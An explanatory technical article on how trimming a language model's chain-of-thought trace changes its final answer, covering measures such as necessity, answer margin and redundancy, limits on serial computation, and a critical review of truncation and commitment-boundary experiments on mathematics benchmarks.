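# Fragile and robust answers when a chain of thought is trimmed

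## What it means to trim a reasoning trace and for an answer to flip

Many language models write out their working before they answer a question. This text is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, and it can be long. In *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that one small model used an average of about 3,700 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and about 15,800 on the harder AIME, an American contest for school students.

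Trimming a trace means removing its end, single steps or single words after the model has finished writing it. The model then answers again from what remains. Sometimes the answer stays the same when most of the trace is removed, and sometimes it changes when one short line is deleted. Li and colleagues trimmed traces to make models cheaper to run. Other researchers want to know whether the answer depends on the written reasoning at all. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this by cutting traces after each sentence, all the way down to an empty trace, and collecting the model's answer each time. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics problems and from models whose traces can be inspected, and it may not apply to other tasks.

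Deleting text from a trace can change the answer because a model generates each token from the question and everything written so far, so the trace is part of the input when the model writes its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) likens the written tokens to variables in a program, which hold intermediate values for later use. In its experiments, removing tokens that held no result did not lower performance, while replacing stored values with random ones changed the output. Deleting a number does not always change the answer, though, because the model may be able to work it out without writing it down, or may never have used it.

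### A five-line example

Suppose a model gets this problem: a school orders 17 boxes of 24 pencils and 13 boxes of 36 pens; how many pencils and pens is that together? The model writes:

1. The question asks for the number of pencils and pens together.
2. Pencils: 17 × 24 = 408.
3. Pens: 13 × 36 = 468.
4. Check on the pens: 10 × 36 = 360 and 3 × 36 = 108, which makes 468.
5. The total is the pencils plus the pens.

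It then answers 876, which is right. Suppose also that this model can add two three-digit numbers without writing anything down but cannot reliably multiply two-digit numbers that way.

Deleting line 1 changes nothing, because the question still appears above the trace. Line 2 is the only place where 408 appears, so without it the model has to multiply and add in one step, and may well write 856. Lines 3 and 4 both contain 468, so deleting either one does no harm, but deleting both would leave the model without the number of pens.

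The example depends on line 5 stating the sum without working it out. If the line read "408 + 468 = 876", the model could copy the answer from it, whichever other lines were trimmed. Real traces often contain lines that state the answer. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, call these shortcut steps and remove them before measuring anything. They then check that the rest of the trace still leads to the right answer, and discard the traces that fail.

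### The terms

A *step* is one unit of the trace, here a line. Lanham and colleagues used sentences instead. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, split traces at blank lines and before words such as "So" or "Wait", then merged any piece shorter than twelve words into the one before it.

An experimenter can get an answer from a trimmed trace in two ways. For a *forced answer*, the experimenter closes the reasoning with the model's own end-of-reasoning marker and adds a prompt such as "Therefore, the answer is", so the model has to answer from what remains of the trace. In *resumed generation*, the model may continue reasoning after the edit. If line 2 is missing, it can multiply 17 by 24 again on a new line and still arrive at 876. The same deletion may therefore change the forced answer but not the resumed one.

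A *flip* is a change in the final answer after an edit. Here it means a change from correct to incorrect, unless stated otherwise. *Answer retention* is the share of cases in which the trimmed trace gives the same answer as the full one. In the example, retention is four out of five across the possible deletions of a single line. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (Chowdhury and Manocha, 2026) compares the answer from each trimmed trace with the model's own earlier answer, so a wrong answer that stays the same counts as retained. Zhai and colleagues keep only traces that end in the right answer.

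The *necessity* of a step is how much worse the answer fares when that step goes and the rest stays. Chowdhury and Manocha measure it by the probability that the model gives to its original answer:

necessity of a step = log p(answer | full trace) − log p(answer | trace without the step)

Suppose the model gives 876 a probability of 0.98 with all five lines, 0.10 without line 2 and 0.97 without line 3. Using natural logarithms, line 2 then has a necessity of about 2.3 and line 3 of about 0.01. Line 4 would score about as low as line 3. Lines 3 and 4 matter a great deal together, but neither line's score shows this. Chowdhury and Manocha warn that steps that can stand in for each other may each get a low score even though the answer depends on having one of them.

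*Sufficiency*, by contrast, is whether the retained part of a trace is enough to produce the answer without the rest. In the example, lines 2 and 3 together are sufficient, but lines 3 and 4 are not. Nikankin and colleagues sample five forced answers from the retained steps and accept those steps if at least four answers are correct. Chowdhury and Manocha require only that the answer stay the same, but they also try a stricter version in which the probabilities of the rival answers must stay roughly the same too.

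The *minimal core* is the smallest set of steps that still gives the same answer. There may be more than one. In the example, lines 2 and 3 form a minimal core, and so do lines 2 and 4. The only way to be certain of finding one is to try every subset of the steps, and while five lines have 32 subsets, forty lines have more than a trillion. Chowdhury and Manocha therefore start from the full trace and repeatedly remove the step whose removal seems to do the least harm, stopping when removing any remaining step would change the answer. Removing steps one at a time can miss a smaller core. The size of the core depends on what counts as a step. In their tests, it made up 49% of the steps when they divided traces into sentences and 67% when they divided them into paragraphs.

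### Who chooses what to remove

How much a trace can lose depends on how the experimenter picks the deletions. One can look for the least harmful part, take a random part, or look for the most harmful part. For the pencils and pens it is possible to count every case:

| Lines removed | Least harmful choice | Random choice | Most harmful choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 876 survives | survives in 4 of 5 cases | flips |
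| 2 | 876 survives | survives in 5 of 10 cases | flips |
| 3 | 876 survives | survives in 2 of 10 cases | flips |
| 4 | flips | flips in all 5 cases | flips |

Deleting three of the trace's five lines under the first rule leaves the answer unchanged, but a single deletion under the last rule flips it. The model and the trace are the same in every column. A *robust answer* survives large removals and a *fragile answer* flips after a small one, but these terms have meaning only once the report states how the deleted lines are chosen.

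Chowdhury and Manocha found the same kind of gap in actual traces. When they aimed to remove half of the steps, average retention was 79% if they searched for harmless deletions one at a time, 70% if they ranked the steps once by necessity and removed the lowest-ranked, and 47% if they removed steps at random. The comparison somewhat favours the search, because when it ran out of harmless deletions before reaching half, they scored the longer trace that was left.

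Searching takes many runs of the model, so some researchers instead guess which part can be removed with the least harm. Li and colleagues used entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about each token as it wrote it. They reasoned that steps written with little uncertainty add little information. On 50 problems, they replaced steps with a marker for a skipped step, starting with the lowest-entropy steps. Accuracy held steady with up to 80% of the steps replaced. When they started with the highest-entropy steps, accuracy fell immediately. Removing steps at random also reduced accuracy substantially.

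*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests the same idea on six models and finds that keeping the high-entropy sentences did no better than keeping random ones. On the two data sets for which it tabulates results, one of competition mathematics and one of logic puzzles, keeping high-entropy sentences scored lower than keeping random ones for every model, though sometimes only slightly.

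Part of the disagreement may come from the unit of measurement. Li and colleagues matched their removals by number of steps. Low-entropy steps tend to be short, so removing 80% of them took out only about 40% of the tokens. A random 80% of the steps would normally contain far more text. The later study compared the methods more fairly by giving each the same number of tokens. With either unit, a rule for picking out harmless steps has to beat random deletion of the same amount of text before we can call its choice the least harmful.

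### One answer or an average

Many studies report accuracy on a whole data set before and after trimming. That is useful to someone who wants cheaper models, but it is a poor measure of how fragile any single answer is, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. When Li and colleagues removed 80% of the steps from one model's traces, its accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 fell from 63.3% to 56.7%, a net loss of two correct answers. Two correct answers may have become wrong, or six may have become wrong while four wrong ones became correct. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the same model's accuracy rose by about two points after trimming.

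Lanham and colleagues found that on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, their model scored 42% without a trace and 43% with one. Cutting the trace short still changed the answer more often there than on any of their other seven tasks except AQuA, a set of algebra problems. The reasoning was changing many answers, but about as often to a wrong option as to the right one, so accuracy barely changed.

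Averages also hide differences between traces. Zhai and colleagues describe two traces from one model on MATH-500. The model needed only the first of 86 steps to reach the right answer in one trace, but all 45 steps in the other.

### Two controls

Every trimming test needs a run in which the experimenter removes nothing and asks for the answer again in the same way. Models usually pick their tokens partly at random, and the prompt that forces an answer also differs from how the model finished the first time. If the five full lines yield 876 in nine tries out of ten, one failure in ten after a deletion is no sign that the deleted line mattered. Such variation between runs may partly explain a result from Chowdhury and Manocha. Their search accepted only deletions that kept the answer, so it should have retained every answer, but it retained 79%.

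The other control is to ask for the answer with no trace at all. A model that can multiply 17 by 24 without writing it down would get 876 from the question alone, so its answer would look robust to any deletion even though it never depended on the trace. Lanham and colleagues saw this on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, where their model was right 96% of the time with or without a trace. On AQuA, the trace raised accuracy from 28% to 43%, so trimming it could lower accuracy.

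Nikankin and colleagues apply this control when choosing problems, keeping only those the model gets wrong without reasoning in at least four out of five tries. Zhai and colleagues start their measurements from a trace of one step. When one step is enough, their measure alone cannot show whether the model needed that step or could have answered from just the question.

### What a flip can mean

Suppose both controls are in place, and removing line 2 changes the answer from 876 to 856. One possible explanation is that even with the full trace, 876 was only slightly more probable than its strongest rival, so almost any change to the text could have changed the answer. Later sections call this lead the answer margin. A small margin in one trace is different from a low fresh success rate, which is the share of independent full attempts that end in the right answer.

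The answer may instead have flipped because the model depended on the trimmed text. It needed the number 408, which appeared nowhere else. While that number was there, the answer may have had a wide lead.

The test itself may also have caused the flip. A trace whose numbering jumps from 1 to 3, or that is cut off mid-argument and followed by a request for an answer, is unlike the text the model normally produces, so the model may handle it badly whatever the missing line contained. Deleting line 3 instead gives a rough check, since it leaves the same kind of gap but every number in line 3 also appears in line 4. If the model still answers 876 without line 3 but not without line 2, the gap alone is a poor explanation for the flip. The check does not show how wide the lead was, and more than one of these causes can contribute to the same flip.

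## Why one small removal can change the answer

Whether a deletion flips an answer depends on how far ahead the correct answer was and on how much of that lead came from the deleted text. The size of the lead is the answer margin:

m = log p(correct) − log p(strongest rival)

The margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Both probabilities are for the forced answer, given the question and one particular trace. A margin of 0 means the two answers are equally likely, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A deletion changes the most probable answer when it lowers the margin by more than the margin's original value.

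For several deletions at once, the simplest assumption is that their costs add up:

margin after trimming = m − sum of the costs of the deleted steps

This is a simplification, because how much removing one step matters usually depends on which other steps remain. But it is enough to show that two answers can be fragile for quite different reasons.

A step's cost differs from its necessity because necessity does not take rival answers into account. In the pencil problem, deleting line 2 lowered the probability of 876 from 0.98 to 0.10, a necessity of about 2.3. If 856 has all the remaining probability both before and after the deletion, the margin falls from 3.9 to −2.2, so the step's cost is 6.1. Necessity alone does not show whether the answer flipped, since an answer with a probability of 0.10 could still lead if all its rivals were less likely.

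### Three traces with invented numbers

Suppose three traces each have five steps and lead to the correct answer. The last two columns give the margin left after a deletion.

| Case | Margin with the full trace | Cost of each step | Costliest step deleted | Other four deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.5 for all five | 5.5 | 4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 for all five | 0.1 | −1.4 |
| C | 6 | 7 for one, 0.5 for the other four | −1 | 4 |

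In case A, no deletion flips the answer, and the margin is still 3.5 with all five steps removed. Case B has the same steps, but the correct answer starts barely ahead. It stays the same after one deletion, but any second deletion flips it.

In case C the correct answer was far ahead, but most of its lead came from one step, perhaps one containing a number that the model cannot work out again. Deleting that step flips the answer, while deleting the other four together does not. The experiments that remove individual steps can test how often real traces look like this.

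If there are only two candidate answers, the probability of the correct one is 1/(1 + e^−m), which is about 0.998 in cases A and C and 0.65 in case B. An experimenter can therefore tell B from C without deleting anything, by repeatedly sampling the forced answer from the full trace. Ten samples will all be correct about 98% of the time in case C and about 1% of the time in case B. Telling A from C requires a deletion, because their margins are equal and sampling can't separate them.

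All of these samples start from the same finished trace; a later section compares fragility with the success of fresh attempts.

Case B also shows how much the control run can matter. The model answers wrongly 35% of the time in that run, with nothing removed, and about 48% of the time after one deletion.

### When the costs do not add up

In case D the margin is again 6, and the answer depends on a number that appears twice, like 468 in the pencil problem. Deleting either copy alone doesn't change the margin, but deleting both lowers it by 7 and flips the answer. Adding the two separate effects would wrongly predict that deleting both changes nothing.

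Many experimenters use a leave-one-out test, which deletes each step in turn and puts it back before deleting the next. In case D, this test ranks both copies below any step whose deletion causes a drop of 0.5. Deleting every pair of steps would reveal the problem, but a forty-step trace has 780 pairs, and this method would still miss the importance of a number that appears three times.

A search works better if, after each deletion, it remeasures the loss from removing each remaining step. Once the first copy is gone, removing the second would cause a loss of 7, so the search keeps it. This may partly explain why Chowdhury and Manocha retained more answers when they searched for harmless deletions one at a time than when they ranked all the steps once at the start.

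The effects of separate removals can also add up to more than the effect of removing everything at once. In the pencil problem without its checking line, the model needs both 408 and 468. Removing either number might have an effect of 7, but removing both will probably have an effect of less than 14, because losing one number is already enough to prevent the correct answer.

### What the model can work out again

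How much removing a step affects the answer also depends on whether the model can recompute what the step contained. When the model is forced to answer, it has only a few forward passes to do this, each of which is one run through the network's layers and produces one token.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains why a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can perform only a limited number of successive operations in one pass. Each layer uses only the results of the layer below it, so the number of layers sets the limit. A longer input gives the network more to process in parallel, but it does not add layers. When the model writes a token and reads it back, however, the next pass can start from the result of the last one, so a long calculation in which each step depends on the one before can continue through the written trace after the layers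 have run out.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a network into elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and measure the longest sequence that has to run in order. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, because the network can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest such sequence between one readable piece of text and the next. Among Google's open Gemma 3 models, it is at most 4,490 for the smallest and at most 11,662 for the largest.

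These counts are far larger than the number of reasoning steps that a model can take in one pass, because a single layer uses up dozens of operations. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the width of the network, S is the length of the text in tokens, and each logarithm is rounded up. With a width of 4,096 and a text of 32,768 tokens, each layer adds about 80, so sixty layers give a depth of about 4,800. Doubling the width adds only 4 per layer, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth has grown slowly in open models and that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

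Other designs could greatly raise the limit. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes a token, and a latent-reasoning model passes its internal state forward instead of text. Models of either kind could rebuild more of a missing step, so the same deletion might be less likely to change their answers. Outsiders cannot measure the depth of closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist has put its depth at less than twice GPT-4's, and Sheffield and colleagues think an increase of two or three times over its immediate predecessors is possible.

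### What happens when the whole trace goes

A limit on depth matters only if the problem needs more depth than one pass has. He and colleagues define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any computation of fixed depth and reasonable size can reach on it. They prove that if an experimenter replaces a trace with text that does not depend on its contents, such as filler or a repeat of the question, accuracy cannot exceed this ceiling. This holds for every transformer, however it was trained.

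To test the theorem, He and colleagues gave models a list of rearrangements of five objects, each drawn from a set of 60, and asked which single rearrangement has the same effect as applying the whole list in order. According to earlier work in complexity theory, a computation of fixed depth can do no better on long lists than guess, which is right one time in 60. Small transformers that learned to write the running result after each item solved lists of every length tested, up to 128 items. When the running results were erased, the models did no better than guessing. Models that had learned the task without writing running results did well only on short lists, though adding layers let them handle somewhat longer ones.

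This task also shows how a model can need its trace without needing any one line of it. Suppose a model has written 128 running results. If someone deletes one from the middle, the last line still has the answer. If they delete the last line instead, the model has to apply one more rearrangement to the result before it, which it should be able to do in one pass. If they delete the last forty lines, the model has to combine forty rearrangements at once, and a small network will probably fail. A leave-one-out test would identify no necessary step, even though the model can only guess without the trace.

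He and colleagues also prove a result that covers partial deletions. If an edit is simple enough for a fixed-depth computation to perform, the forced answer afterwards can be no more accurate than the best fixed-depth computation given the question and what remains of the trace. This fits the idea that a deletion does harm when the model cannot make up for the missing text in one pass. But the theorem sets only an upper limit on accuracy and does not identify which steps a given model needs. It also concerns what happens as inputs grow longer, so it does not show that any particular calculation is too hard for a particular model.

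Nobody knows the ceilings of ordinary mathematics problems. On MATH-500 and AIME, erasing the trace lowered the accuracy of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the trace's sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the trace did. Shuffled sentences still contain every intermediate result, so the models may have been combining them in the final pass. Some sentences may also have stated the answer outright.

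### How much models solve without writing

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many steps models can take without written reasoning. In their puzzle, several branches of equal length run out from a central point. The model receives a list of the connections and the end point of one branch, and has to name the first point on that branch. Nothing near the centre shows which branch is correct, so the model has to follow the connections along the whole branch.

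A small transformer with eight layers learned to do this for branches of three steps. GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3-32B reached five steps after fine-tuning (further training on the puzzle). GPT-5.4 reached seven with its reasoning switched off and a few solved examples in its prompt. Xu and colleagues used a lenient standard, counting a length as solved if a model did detectably better than chance with at least one number of branches. When trained to write out the path instead, models solved branches of twenty steps after only 20 training updates.

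What a model can recompute depends on its training as well as its design, including its number of layers. Models trained on five steps could go on to solve up to eight, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight did no better than chance. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers managed at least fifteen steps in one pass after training on a mixture of short and long problems. Success on this puzzle may therefore be a poor guide to multiplication or algebra. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and the study did not report results for newer models.

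Models can sometimes solve school mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports an accuracy of around 0.2 with no reasoning steps in French, Chinese and some other languages on MGSM, a multilingual set of grade-school word problems. Signs of unwritten reasoning seemed to grow stronger as model size increased from 7 to 32 billion parameters, but they largely disappeared on a multilingual version of AIME. The paper concludes that the trace mainly brings out an answer the model has already computed. That seems too strong, since an accuracy of 0.2 means that about four in five answers were wrong without written steps.

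For this reason alone, more capable models should tolerate more trimming on easy problems. Suppose the step whose removal causes the large loss in case C is a multiplication. For a model that can do the multiplication in one pass, removing the step might cause a loss of 0.5 instead of 7, which turns case C into case A. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the best length for a trace gets shorter as models become more capable, because their internal states capture more of the task. This point is about how much a model should write, and doesn't show which parts of an existing trace could be removed.

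If a newer model keeps more of its answers on grade-school problems when its trace is trimmed, this may only be because those problems are easier for it. It could still depend on its trace just as heavily for hard problems. A fairer comparison would test each model on problems it cannot solve without a trace, which is how Nikankin and colleagues choose theirs.

### What the mathematics of disturbed reasoning covers

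Two other theoretical papers ask how errors travel through a chain of reasoning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, study small changes to the question. They treat reasoning as the same function applied K times, so that each hidden state depends on the one before it and on the question:

h_k = f(h_{k−1}, x)

Here x is a vector that represents the question. Their main assumption, Lipschitz continuity, limits how fast differences can grow. If two hidden states and two questions differ, the next hidden states differ by at most γ times the first difference plus C times the second. They also assume that γ is less than 1. If δ is the change to the question and ε_K the resulting change in the final state, then

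‖ε_K‖ ≤ (Aγ^K + C(1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ)) × ‖δ‖

where A is the largest ratio between the change after the first step and the change to the question. As K grows, the factor in front of ‖δ‖ approaches C/(1 − γ). Wang and colleagues conclude that more steps damp a disturbance but can never remove it completely. They add a tolerance R, the amount by which the final state can move before the change matters. R plays much the same part as the answer margin, since a larger R lets the answer survive a larger disturbance.

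The formula gives damping only for some values of A. If γ = 0.5 and C = 1, the limit is 2. With A = 4, the factor falls from 3 after one step to 2.5 and then 2.25. But in the paper's set-up the first step starts from a hidden state of zero, so A cannot be larger than C. With A = 1, the factor rises from 1.5 to 1.75 and then 1.875. The proof also does not support the claim that some disturbance always remains, because the true effect can shrink to zero even if its upper bound does not.

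The experiments also provide some independent support for the damping. Wang and colleagues gave four models differently worded prompts and measured how much the answers varied. The variation generally fell as the number of steps rose, then levelled off. However, they averaged these results over all the models, and note that stronger models tend to write longer reasoning and give steadier answers, which could produce part of the trend.

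Deleting a step differs from the disturbance in this set-up, which changes the question and keeps every step in place. If one hidden state were changed and the question left alone, the bound on the damage would shrink by the factor γ at each later step, so an early mistake would gradually fade. The effect of a missing number may not fade, because a real model can look back at line 2 whenever it needs 408, and it can't do that once line 2 is gone.

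In *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought*, Cui, He and colleagues (2024) analyse errors in intermediate steps. Their model is a transformer with a single, simplified attention layer whose parameters have a fixed form. Its prompt contains worked examples, each with an input x, an intermediate result z and a final answer y. The inputs are random numbers from a normal distribution, z is a weighted sum of them, and y is z plus noise. For a new problem, the model predicts z and then uses that prediction to find y.

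They compare two ways of taking the last step. In one, the model sees only the intermediate results. In the other, it also sees the original inputs and predicts better, because the inputs partly make up for errors in the intermediate results. How much it relies on each depends on the problem. With 19 input numbers and a noise variance of 1, their formula gives a weight of 0.8 to the intermediate result and 0.2 to the input. A language model that answers from a trimmed trace can also still see the question, which is one reason a damaged step doesn't always ruin the answer.

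Cui and colleagues then add random noise to the worked examples. They show mathematically that noise in the inputs or intermediate results raises the expected error more than the same amount of noise in the final answers. The noise is in the examples that the model learns from, not in its own working, and no step is removed, so the result doesn't show that the middle steps of a trace are the dangerous ones to delete. Neither this analysis nor the bound of Wang and colleagues is a theorem about deleting steps from a large model's trace.

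## Experiments that cut off the end of the trace

The simplest way to trim a trace is to keep the opening steps, discard the rest and ask for the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut traces this way sentence by sentence, using an assistant model with 175 billion parameters and sampling 100 traces for each multiple-choice question. They recorded how often the answer from the shortened trace matched the answer from the full one. If the answer had stopped changing by some point, they treated the later sentences as post-hoc reasoning, which the model writes after the conclusion is settled.

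Each task's score, called the area over the curve, is roughly the average share of cuts that change the answer. The same model gave robust answers on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions that scored 0.02, and fragile answers on AQuA, a set of algebra problems that scored 0.44. On AQuA, the forced answers seldom matched the final one until the last two sentences were in place. LogiQA had the second-highest score, 0.26, and no other task scored above 0.12.

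These traces averaged only four sentences. Models trained to reason at length write far more, which leaves more to cut.

### How much of the end a reasoning model can lose

Zhai and colleagues made the same kind of cut in long traces. They took 60 problems from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, collected three traces per problem from each of four models, and kept the 1,880 traces that ended in the right answer. For each trace they forced an answer after the first step, then after the first two steps, and so on. They recorded the shortest opening part, or prefix, that gave the right answer. If that prefix has k* of the trace's N steps, then

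redundancy = 1 − k*/N

A 20-step trace whose first four steps are enough therefore has a redundancy of 80%. The table gives the averages and the results when a different model, GPT-4o mini, answered from the same prefixes.

| Model | Problems | Average steps in trace | Median steps needed | Redundancy | Redundancy with GPT-4o mini as reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 12.0 | 1 | 77.8% | 58.1% |
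| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 21.3 | 2 | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 23.0 | 1 | 92.5% | 59.7% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 46.1 | 1 | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | GSM8K | 5.5 | 1 | 67.5% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill-7B | MATH-500 | 32.4 | 5 | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | GSM8K | 16.4 | 1 | 90.6% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | MATH-500 | 61.6 | 1 | 90.9% | 31.0% |

In six of the eight rows, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the traces. GPT-4o mini usually needed more, and the difference is largest for Qwen3, at nearly 60 percentage points. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is especially good at reading its own style of reasoning. But Qwen3 may also just be better at mathematics than GPT-4o mini, so it can finish more problems from the first step alone.

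Redundancy was lower on harder problems. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH-500, it ranged from 46% for R1-Distill-7B to 85% for QwQ. The amount of reasoning the models needed changed much more. Qwen3's redundancy fell only from 94% on the easiest level to 83% on the hardest, while the average number of steps it needed rose from 1 to 30.5.

Different traces for the same problem had fairly similar redundancy. The average standard deviation within a problem was 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. But for R1-Distill-7B, the gap between the most and least redundant traces for a problem averaged about 25 points, so one trace's redundancy only roughly predicts another's. QwQ and Qwen3 varied less, partly because many of their traces were already close to the maximum.

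That maximum depends on length. If one step is enough, a trace of 5 steps has a redundancy of 80% and a trace of 50 steps has 98%, although the model needed only one step in both. Redundancy is therefore a better measure of how much text a model wastes than of how little it needs. There is also an unexplained discrepancy between two of Zhai and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500. Their main result is 69%, but when they tested whether their rule for merging short steps mattered, they got about 76% under every version of the rule.

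### The first correct answer is not the settled one

The measurements start from a prefix of one step, so they lack a control with no trace. This matters for the 86-step DeepSeek-R1 trace mentioned earlier. The problem gives the domain of log x² as x < a or x > b and asks for a + b, which is 0. A capable model could probably answer this from the question alone, and if so, a redundancy of 99% gives no information about what the trace contributed.

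It is unclear how many of the one-step cases are like this. When He and colleagues erased the traces of models with up to 32 billion parameters, they measured large losses on MATH-500, which suggests that such models can't solve many of these problems without written work. Yet QwQ, which has 32 billion parameters, needed only one step in more than half of its correct MATH-500 traces. Perhaps the first step often completes much of the solution. Or the two ways of forcing an answer may have left the models different amounts of room to calculate after the cut.

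Another problem is that the first correct answer may not last. Suppose a trace has ten steps, and the forced answer is right after step 2, wrong after steps 3 to 7, and right from step 8 onwards. The trace's redundancy is 80%, because the first two steps are enough to produce the right answer. But cutting only the last five steps makes the answer wrong. A redundancy of 80% means that cutting the last 80% of the steps leaves the answer correct, but smaller cuts may still make it wrong.

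Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, measured the convergence point, after which the answer stays the same. In the ten-step example, this is step 8, or 80% of the way through. They made a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, give an answer after every sentence of its trace. The most common convergence point was about 80% of the way through the trace on both GSM8K and MATH-500, and about 90% on AIME and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, it was close to zero.

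In Zhai and colleagues' test, R1-Distill-7B, a smaller model of the same kind, gave its first correct answer on MATH-500 after an average of 39% of the steps. The gap is in the expected direction, but the comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and different definitions of a step, and Liu and Wang also counted traces that settled on a wrong answer.

Noise also biases both measures, in opposite directions. Suppose a trace has 50 possible cuts, and at each one the forced answer has an independent 2% chance of being right by luck. There is then a 40% chance that a lucky answer in the first half makes the trace look highly redundant. Now suppose the model has settled on its answer by the halfway point, but each forced answer after that has an independent 2% chance of being wrong for an unrelated reason. There is then a 40% chance that such an error makes the answer look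 unsettled until later. Measuring the share of correct answers at each fixed cut avoids both problems. In a smaller test on MATH-500, Zhai and colleagues found that readers needed at least the first half of a trace to answer correctly 75 to 85% of the time, even though all the traces had ended correctly.

### Does training reward endless reasoning?

Zhai and colleagues also try to explain why the traces are so long. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding a correct final answer, whatever the length of the trace. A model's policy is its rule for choosing what to do next. According to their theorem, no policy that stops in a finite expected time can be optimal under such a reward.

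In their simplified setup, a problem requires K successful advances. At each step the model can idle, stop, or attempt an advance, which succeeds with probability p. The reward is 1 if the model has at least K successes when it stops, and 0 otherwise.

A policy that attempts advances until it has K successes and then stops is certain to succeed, and it takes K/p attempts on average (six if K is 3 and p is 0.5). This policy is optimal because no policy can do better than certain success, and its expected stopping time is finite, so the theorem as stated is false.

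The proof constructs such a policy. It takes any policy with a finite expected stopping time and makes the model continue whenever it would have stopped with fewer than K successes. The new policy is certain to succeed and takes at most K/p more steps on average, so its expected stopping time is also finite.

The mistake is in the argument that the original policy must sometimes fail. Zhai and colleagues treat the number of successes in M attempts as binomial, like the number of heads in M coin tosses. That is correct if M doesn't depend on the results of the attempts, but not if the model stops based on those results. For example, when K is 1 and the model stops at its first success, a run of five attempts always contains exactly one success.

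Most of the claim holds if the model cannot detect whether an attempt has worked. There is then always some chance, at least (1 − p)^M, that it has stopped too soon, so another attempt always helps a little. The same is true if the model has some evidence of success but the evidence is never conclusive, which is fairly realistic because a model does not have the answer key. Strictly, there is then no best policy, because a longer policy always comes closer to certainty, but a model that never stops never gives an answer.

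But the incentive to continue soon becomes tiny. With K = 1 and p = 0.5, ten unseen attempts succeed 99.9% of the time, and an eleventh adds only 0.05 percentage points.

Without that assumption, we can conclude only that a reward that ignores length doesn't discourage padding. A model earns the same reward whether it stops after its last necessary step or continues for forty unnecessary ones. Such training permits redundant text without favouring it, and even a small penalty on length would make the shorter trace score higher. The theorem therefore can't explain why the traces in the experiment are as long as they are. The simplified model also assumes that further reasoning never turns a right answer into a wrong one.

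### The commitment boundary

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the sentence at which a model settles on its answer. They tested three open models on MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA and a set of logic puzzles. They discarded every trace where the model was already right without any reasoning, a control that Zhai and colleagues left out.

After each sentence they forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence, the probability of its leading answer (in practice, of that answer's first token). If p_i is the confidence after sentence i, then

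rise at sentence i = p_i − p_{i−1}

The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence. For gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Confidence was mostly close to either its level without a trace or its level with the full trace.

Where the boundary fell depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 reached it after 13 to 23% of the tokens in the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%. Before the boundary, many traces passed through confident guesses that the model later dropped. These traces were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. Separate traces for one problem tended to share wrong guesses. After the boundary, the text was full of rechecking and doubt, but the forced answer hardly changed.

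Scalena and colleagues then damaged the text on each side of the boundary in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025. They changed a randomly chosen share of the numbers, each by between 1 and 5.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer unchanged, damage up to the boundary | Answer unchanged, damage after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

It makes sense that earlier damage does more harm, because the text up to the boundary contains the values from which the model gets its answer. If those values are wrong, the answer will probably be wrong too. When the damage comes later, the model can still read the original working.

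The design makes the contrast larger, though. Scalena and colleagues removed everything after the boundary when they damaged the earlier text, so no later line could repeat a lost number or correct a mistake. When they damaged the later text, they kept the earlier part, which was already sufficient by itself. A fairer test would damage the earlier numbers and keep the rest of the trace.

The results for later damage also show that text can be unnecessary and still affect the answer. In this test, removing everything after the boundary never changed the answer, but altering half of the numbers in that text changed it 28% of the time. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later steps have little or no influence on the answer, which fits the deletion results better than the results with altered numbers.

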